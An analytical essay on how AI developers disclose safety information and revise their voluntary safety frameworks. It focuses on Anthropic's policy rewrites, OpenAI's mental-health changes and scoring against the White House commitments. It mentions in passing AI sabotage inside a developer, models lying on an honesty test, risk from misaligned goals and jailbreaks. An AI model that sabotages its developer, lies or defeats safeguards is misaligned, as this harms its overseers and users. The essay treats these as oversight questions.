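# The Legal and Practical Weight of AI Developers' Informal Safety Disclosures

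## What AI developers disclose about safety, and through which channels

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also decide what each model will refuse to do and who may use it. The public learns most of this from the companies, which choose the form of disclosure.

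An informal disclosure is a public statement about safety that no law required the developer to make in that form. A filing is a document that the law requires the developer to give to a regulator or publish, with penalties for falsehood. Most of what developers disclose about safety is informal, and these statements differ a good deal in how carefully developers prepare them and how easily they can drop them.

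### The channels, from least to most formal

The least formal disclosures are executives' social media posts and interviews. Nobody outside the company has to check these statements, and nothing stops the executive from changing position later. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of how well the company resisted temptations like adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he announced erotica for adult users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, set the two remarks side by side. They don't strictly contradict each other, since an avatar and erotic text are different products, and Altman had conceded in the interview that "sometimes we do get tempted". Still, anyone who had treated the August remark as company policy would have been wrong by October.

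Blog posts and release notes are statements by the company as a whole, but only the company checks them, and it can edit them at any time. They can be very brief even when they contain important safety information. A one-sentence entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes, reports that the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. Companies may also disclose a change only after making it. In an example that concerns quality more than safety, OpenAI cut one model's reasoning time on 10 January 2026 (and cut one setting further by accident), but the log entry explaining this is dated 4 February.

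A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's staff write the card and run most of the tests. Outside bodies sometimes test the model too. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the nonprofit evaluator METR among those it has worked with. A card describes a model at release, and later versions get an addendum or a new card, so readers can at least compare each card with the next.

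Risk reports are newer and broader in scope. In them, a developer assesses whether it should keep building and releasing its models given the risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. It shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake who can elect directors, and has outside parties review them. This is more checking than a system card usually gets, though Anthropic set up the arrangement itself.

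A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also include terms for their own revision, and Anthropic, for example, revised its policy in February 2026. Some frameworks are worded more firmly than others. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". METR found that the frameworks mostly state intentions about outside checking.

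Developers have also made pledges to governments. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models, and to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also promised to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new release, which is more or less what a system card does. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. The pledge would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and it had no enforcement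 terms.

The second big pledge came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, which is unusually easy to check. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, compared with twenty signatories.

Filings are the most formal channel. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which was previously optional. Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary one. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, serves SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". According to Anthropic's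 July 2026 summary, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy's thresholds do not. The voluntary policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which is missing from the summary of the compliance framework. The document that contains a promise can therefore matter as much as the promise's content. Securities law requires separate filings, such as the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public.

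### Four kinds of statement

Any of these channels can carry four kinds of statement, often within one paragraph, and US courts and regulators do not treat them alike.

- **Present fact.** In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company reported that this coding model was its first "to pass all thresholds across all three evaluations" of cyberattack ability. That was either true or false on the day of publication, which makes a statement of this kind the easiest to challenge.
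- **Commitment.** Meta's "we will stop development" is one. A company can break a commitment without having lied, because it may have meant the words when it wrote them and changed its mind afterwards.
- **Opinion.** OpenAI wrote in the same card that "we do not believe" its tests of ordinary conversation reflected the real-world risk of a coding model. To show that an opinion is false, a challenger usually has to show that the speaker did not hold it, or left out facts that undercut it.
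- **Forecast.** In the post discussed below, Altman predicted that "we are going to be able to safely relax the restrictions". Forecasts can fail honestly, and securities law gives some of them express protection.

Some disclosures are hard to classify as either statements of fact or promises. OpenAI writes in its framework, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. The sentence is worded as a present fact, but most readers would take it as a promise about the next model. A lawyer suing over it would have to choose whether to treat it as a fact or a promise.

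### Four tests of accountability weight

How much a disclosure is worth to someone outside the company, its accountability weight, comes down to four questions:

1. Can anyone compel the developer to do what it said?
2. Is there a penalty if the statement is false?
3. Must the developer give notice when it changes the statement or the practice?
4. Does any official act on it?

Four groups in the United States could hold AI developers legally accountable for their safety disclosures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state consumer-protection laws and, in California, SB 53. Private plaintiffs can sue, usually for damages.

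The White House pledge does badly on the first and third questions. It is less weak on the second than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the companies made their promises in public, and that the FTC has previously treated a failure to keep public promises as a deceptive practice.

A voluntary statement might also come to bind developers more slowly, through negligence law. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a danger before release, one that skips the test may have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised to run the test. This seems right, but it helps only after someone has been hurt and has sued. It also depends on the practice staying common, and Wildeford grants that companies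 can drop a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason. He gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally removed the commitment in early 2025.

### A worked example: Altman's post of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions. NDTV's *ChatGPT To Turn More Human* (2025) reproduces most of the post. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He said the company had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. A new version with more personality would follow in a few weeks. In December, with age checks in place, OpenAI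 would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults".

Altman's claim to have mitigated the problem is a statement of present fact. The whole announcement depends on it, including the plan for a new version and the dated commitment to allow erotica. He gave no figure to support the claim and did not explain what he counted as mitigation. He was more guarded in a reply to a user, writing that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people and that OpenAI would "continue to need" to learn how to protect users in fragile mental states.

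Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that an update of 3 October had cut responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across several mental-health areas. It also estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard mental-health conversations, the updated model met the standards 92% of the time, against 27% for its predecessor. These figures give the word "mitigate" some support, but they all concern the model that OpenAI had just made more careful, while the earlier post was about making ChatGPT less careful.

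OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes its main model as "warmer". OpenAI published test scores for that model and its two predecessors in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), from November. Each score is the share of answers, on hard cases, that did not break OpenAI's rules.

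| Test and document | August model | 3 October model | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, October addendum | 0.273 | 0.926 | – |
| Mental health, November addendum | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance, October addendum | 0.507 | 0.976 | – |
| Emotional reliance, November addendum | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

OpenAI called both declines slight, but they look larger when expressed as failure rates. In the November figures, rule-breaking answers rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). OpenAI chose these cases for their difficulty, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and GPT-5.1 Instant still did far better than the August model. Early measurements on live users suggested that performance improved slightly on mental health and declined on emotional reliance, both with low statistical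 confidence. OpenAI did not connect the lower scores with any decision to relax restrictions. The drop may be a result of the relaxation or a side effect of training a chattier model, and outsiders cannot tell which from the card.

The scores are hard to check. The same August model gets 0.507 on emotional reliance in one document and 0.688 in the other, though OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests measure. But the declines are visible only because OpenAI kept a promise, made in its October blog post, to add both tests to its standard set for future releases. It did so sixteen days later.

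None of these documents explicitly records the relaxation. OpenAI's release notes have entries for 3 and 27 October, and both describe stronger protection for people in distress. The second covers a revision of the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The revision extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania. The lack of an entry for the relaxation proves little, since the release notes have none for the launch of GPT-5.1 either. Still, OpenAI documented the stronger protection in a release note, a blog post, a system card addendum and a revised Model Spec, whereas the relaxation appeared only in a post on X and in two lower scores that OpenAI had not labelled as a relaxation.

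OpenAI missed its December date for allowing erotica in ChatGPT. A spokesperson told a news outlet that the feature would be delayed further, explaining that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten, that advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, and that investors saw little upside. The article does not include a regulator among those who forced the retreat, although OpenAI was by then facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed them for investors among its top business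 risks. In September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

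## How developers have rewritten their safety policies

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, and outsiders can object only to changes they know about. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because the company keeps all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 of July 2026, on one web page. Five come with a redline, a copy marked to show deleted and added words. Most of the known changes are therefore Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic revises its policy more than its rivals do.

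Three of its changes have mattered most to critics:

| Subject and date | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders whom the security standard need not stop (May 2025) | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What Anthropic does if safeguards are not ready (February 2026) | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | On the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
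| Staff who see unredacted risk reports (July 2026) | "Anthropic's regular-clearance staff" | "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)" |

### The early versions

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then promises. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were graded sets of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, among other things, significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. If a model's abilities reached the next level before the safeguards did, Anthropic would have to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

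Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, along with a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and it was candid to publish the list. But the new version also loosened two of the terms that the company had missed, so Anthropic met its own rules partly by changing them. The testing interval went from three months to six, and informal estimates replaced the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such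 margins with confidence, which may well be right.

Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This newer condition is much more likely to be met. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but does not mention this one.

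In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy dropped another early promise, made in 2023, to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time the company reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company was releasing its first ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing.

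Obsolete's complaint that the change was quiet was half right, and the outlet amended its article to reflect this. Anthropic's web page mentioned its new promise, to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not the old promise it replaced. The changelog at the end of the policy PDF did record that Anthropic had decided not to keep the old promise, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive grouped in neat levels.

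Anthropic's spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that the company could update its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes changes somewhat harder, but everyone involved works within arrangements that Anthropic set up, and nobody who relies on the policy has a vote.

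### The security footnote of May 2025

The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", with an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic promises controls against "basic insider risk". It defines a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time.

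The word "sophisticated" therefore describes a person's permissions, regardless of skill, so a junior engineer with the right login would count. The standard still lists "internal employees" among the groups it must stop, but after the change that term no longer covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It expected that a novice seeking help with a weapon would use a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) more often than stolen weights. It also wrote that relatively few employees could steal a model. For models able to automate junior research work, which also fall under ASL-3 security, it considered sabotage by the AI inside the company the main danger. The first argument seems reasonable, but the second is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's job would be well worth stealing, and whoever stole it might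 be less careful with it.

The timing of the change drew more attention than the argument for it. On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, but had not established that it did. Perhaps Anthropic's security would have failed the old standard, or perhaps somebody noticed during the final preparations for using the standard that the footnote required too much. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic did not explain the timing or publish how many employees the new exception covers.

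Anthropic did, however, log the change on its web page, explain it in the changelog and supply a redline. It is easier to dispute the company's description of the change as "a minor revision" than to claim that it hid the change.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Until 2026, the policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. If a finished model lacked the required safeguards and no interim measure was adequate, the company had to withdraw it from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

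Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, including security strong enough to resist the most capable states. Anthropic promises to work towards the second list but does not bind itself to it.

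A conditional version of the pause remains in an appendix and applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the first situation a delay would do Anthropic little harm, and in the second everyone else is already being careful. Anthropic no longer promises to delay in a close race with careless rivals, which was the situation that originally worried people.

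Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was also conditional, because of the escape clause, but the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weak ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same conduct, but they differ in accountability because the new one contains much less that Anthropic could breach. To go ahead with weaker safeguards under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception, acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

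Version 3.0 also added requirements. Anthropic must now publish the risk reports described earlier, which cover some models it uses only internally. If it justifies proceeding partly by citing the risks that other developers already create, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

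Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment and policy. It states that these are "not hard commitments" but goals on which it will grade itself in public. In its first grades, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is not a demanding goal, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

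### The argument over dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement published with the new version. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This ambiguity undermined the company's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act.

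Anthropic's second reason was that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and the US federal government had not acted. Its third was that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND said that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

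A collective action problem underlies all three. If Anthropic stopped training the most advanced models while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on those models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then also the Responsible Scaling Officer, told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that if the company simply stopped training such models, "I don't think we'd have any real credibility to talk about risks at all".

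Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies and led the work on version 3.0, added that if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a ruinous slowdown. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. He also thought the old goals were too remote to motivate anyone, and compared them to running five kilometres in the hope of a world record when a personal best would be a better target.

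This is probably the best argument for the change, and it comes from someone who had little reason to invent it. A rule that punishes a company for an honest finding gives it a motive to reach a different one. Anthropic removed the penalty, but it could instead have let someone else make the finding, since the pressure Karnofsky described exists only because the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is dangerous. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reaches roughly this conclusion and wants outside bodies to write the standards and check compliance with them.

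Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning makes sense on its own terms. He objected to the word "cannot" and thought it should be "will not", because Anthropic could pause but has decided that it would lose too much by doing so. He took the change as an admission that voluntary commitments of this sort don't work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a trend of developers weakening their commitments as profits grow, and argued that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now has a robust commitment against releasing a model it considers highly dangerous.

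Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it, with reservations. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which they had always thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the added risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which they preferred. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi similarly argued that breaking a commitment officially now shows more integrity than doing so silently later.

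Both pieces are still critical of Anthropic. Williams and Freund observe that many people had taken the pause for a binding promise and that the company failed to correct them. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. These points seem fair. Anthropic had benefited for more than two years from being known as the company that would stop, whether or not the footnote made the promise conditional.

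Pressure from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, seems a weak explanation for the timing of Anthropic's new safety policy. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the policy with Hegseth's wish for the military to have unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, and the two stories broke on the same day. But Transformer reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands two days later, which would be odd if it had just rewritten the policy to satisfy the Pentagon. The two disputes also concerned different things, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the policy deals with catastrophic risk from the models.

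### Smaller changes inside the rewrite

Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a long post, and the press covered it widely. Yet the post never uses the word "pause", and there is no redline, perhaps because the two documents differ so much that most of the text would be crossed out. The changelog entry contains only a link to the post and a remark that this is a comprehensive rewrite. Readers have to compare both versions side by side to find out which promises disappeared.

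Such a reading turns up at least four changes that appear in neither the post nor the changelog. One is about how early Anthropic must publish changes to the policy. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.0, it promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can now publish a new rule on the day the rule takes effect. Although the old wording set no minimum period and a few hours' notice would have satisfied it, the change removes the only guarantee that outsiders would see a weaker rule before Anthropic started using it.

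Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy drops an earlier promise to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than the ASL-2 standard. It also removes radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. Williams and Freund noticed this removal and found no explanation for it in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe.

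The fourth change may matter most. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had by then started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new risk reports cover some of the same topics. The new reports must describe the risk but need not show that it is acceptable.

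### The amendments of 2026

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in the next five months and supplied a redline each time. Some amendments tightened the policy. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose where it has cut material from a public report, which it was already doing.

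Other amendments redefined thresholds, and it's hard to say whether these made the policy stricter or looser. In version 3.0, the threshold for "novel" chemical and biological weapons applied to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a moderately resourced team with expert backing.

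Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July. The April version clarified that AI progress as a whole has to double in speed, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons. The company explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". The definition also determines which models are "highly capable", and so when a heavily redacted report must undergo outside review.

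Version 3.4 also narrowed access to risk reports inside the company. Version 3.0 had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees get the unredacted report, and the others get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

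Employees are one of the few checks on what Anthropic cuts from the public version. According to the policy, staff who see the full text can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Fewer employees now see the full text, and the rest may lack information that Anthropic itself considers material. Still, 200 is a lot of potential objectors. Before February 2026 ordinary staff got only summaries, so version 3.4 reverses part of a recent improvement but leaves access wider than it was under version 2.2.

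A further change in July allows each report to describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to rush to analyse the latest developments. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI issued a second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would disclose the adjustment publicly. Anthropic had widened a similar escape clause six months earlier without announcing the change.

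OpenAI was less open about another change. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, called for tests on models that the company had fine-tuned, or trained further, for the kind of misuse in question. Such tests show what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the 2025 version required them only for models whose weights the company intended to release, and that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

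xAI's revision made its policy firmer, at least on paper. Gallagher describes the February 2025 draft as largely placeholders. Under the fuller August 2025 version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It's easier to catch a company breaking a numerical limit like this than a rule about what it "may" do.

### How quiet the revisions were

The developer logged some of the changes described so far, usually with a redline. It published others in the new text without pointing them out in its main summary of changes. In a few cases, it might have removed text without disclosing the removal.

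| How the developer disclosed the change | Number | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, with a marked-up comparison | 8 | Anthropic: insiders (May 2025); research threshold (April 2026); powers of the Trust (April 2026); novel weapons threshold (May 2026); research threshold again, internal sharing, coverage date and notice of redactions (all July 2026) |
| Logged or announced, without one | 4 | Anthropic: testing interval and safety margin (October 2024); pause commitment (February 2026). OpenAI: adjustment to rivals (April 2025) |
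| Published but not pointed out | 7 | Anthropic: wider escape clause (October 2024); promise to define ASL-4 (March 2025); notice of changes, government notification, nuclear and radiological risks, and entry-level researcher threshold (all February 2026). OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models (April 2025) |
| Removed without notice | 1 | Anthropic: White House commitments on its website (2025) |

The single case in the last row is ambiguous because Anthropic seems to have removed a pledge from its website without withdrawing it. In March 2025 the Midas Project reported that the company had taken down its 2023 White House commitments without an announcement. Anthropic responded that it still stood by them. Version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect at the end of that month, gives this some support, since it still cites "our Voluntary White House Commitments (2023)" as something the policy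 helps to satisfy.

"Quietly revised" fairly describes about a third of these changes but is misleading for the rest, including the two that caused the most anger. The insider footnote came with a redline, and the end of the pause commitment came with a press campaign. The exact proportion matters little, since someone else might divide the changes differently. It is more telling that all seven unannounced changes loosened or removed something, although critics have little reason to look for unannounced improvements, so some may have been missed.

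The low figure for removals is also less reassuring than it looks, because developers log some changes themselves, while a silent removal can be found only if somebody saved the old page. Anthropic accounts for 18 of the 20 changes because it keeps its old versions where people can compare them. A developer that overwrites its policy and deletes the previous version would look very stable in a count like this.

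### Change trackers and their blind spots

Several groups try to close this gap by monitoring the documents. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which Gallagher explains records changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Open Terms Archive does similar work on the terms and privacy policies of online services. In *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Naidu (2026) used the archive's records to show that large technology companies had increased their data collection for AI training during 2025, a pattern that would have been hard to see in any single update.

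The basic technique is to have a program save a copy of a page at regular intervals and compare each copy with the one before. When the text differs, a person reads the change and decides whether it matters. This works well for detecting deleted sentences or altered footnotes, and it doesn't depend on the company announcing them.

Comparing versions works less well for a rewrite. When nearly every line has changed, as in version 3.0, the comparison marks almost all of the text, and a reader has to look for each old promise by hand. A tracker also can't recover what a page contained before anyone began saving it, and it covers only the pages on its list, so it may miss promises that executives make in interviews or on social media. Comparisons between companies don't solve these problems. METR has updated its survey of frameworks several developers at a time since August 2024, but the survey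 is meant to show what the policies have in common, not what each company has removed.

The biggest limitation of comparing policy versions is that it misses changes in how a company interprets its own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that critics believed its framework required, and defended itself by calling the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI could do this without changing the framework's text, so a program that compares texts would have reported no change.

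## Outside checks of developers against their promises

Readers can learn what a developer has promised by comparing versions of its policy, but they will find it harder to establish whether the developer keeps those promises. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by scoring what the companies publish. In 2026, a few outside evaluators also began working inside the companies, where they see much more but cannot disclose all of it.

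### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these scoring exercises. It scored all sixteen companies that joined the 2023 White House pledge: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The pledge is three pages long and has no criteria for success, so the researchers wrote their own. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge. As evidence they used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, with a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by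 discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet such commitments, so its members may be better at keeping their promises, or just at documenting that they do.

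Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect unreleased model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got more than two of the three available points. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the scores it reports for individual companies average 17%. The second-lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is odd because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

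### How one score comes about

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", among other things. Wang and colleagues turned this phrase into one indicator. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.

Google and Inflection received the point because both had made trust and safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received zero, which lowered each company's score by 3.3 percentage points.

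Inflection, which scored 37% overall, probably did better than OpenAI and Anthropic on the power of its safety staff because it described the arrangement in a public document and they didn't, though its staff may really have more power. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate evidence, so a company that never wrote about its excellent safety team would score the same as a company with no team.

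Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that the weights are badly guarded.

Some scores are also too generous. Eight of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they got full marks on the four indicators for labelling such content. Those points add up to 13% of the total, the same as Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

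A yes-or-no indicator also can't show when a company has weakened a promise. Anthropic was the only company to get the point for a programme against insider threats. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders its security standard must protect against, but it would presumably keep the point today.

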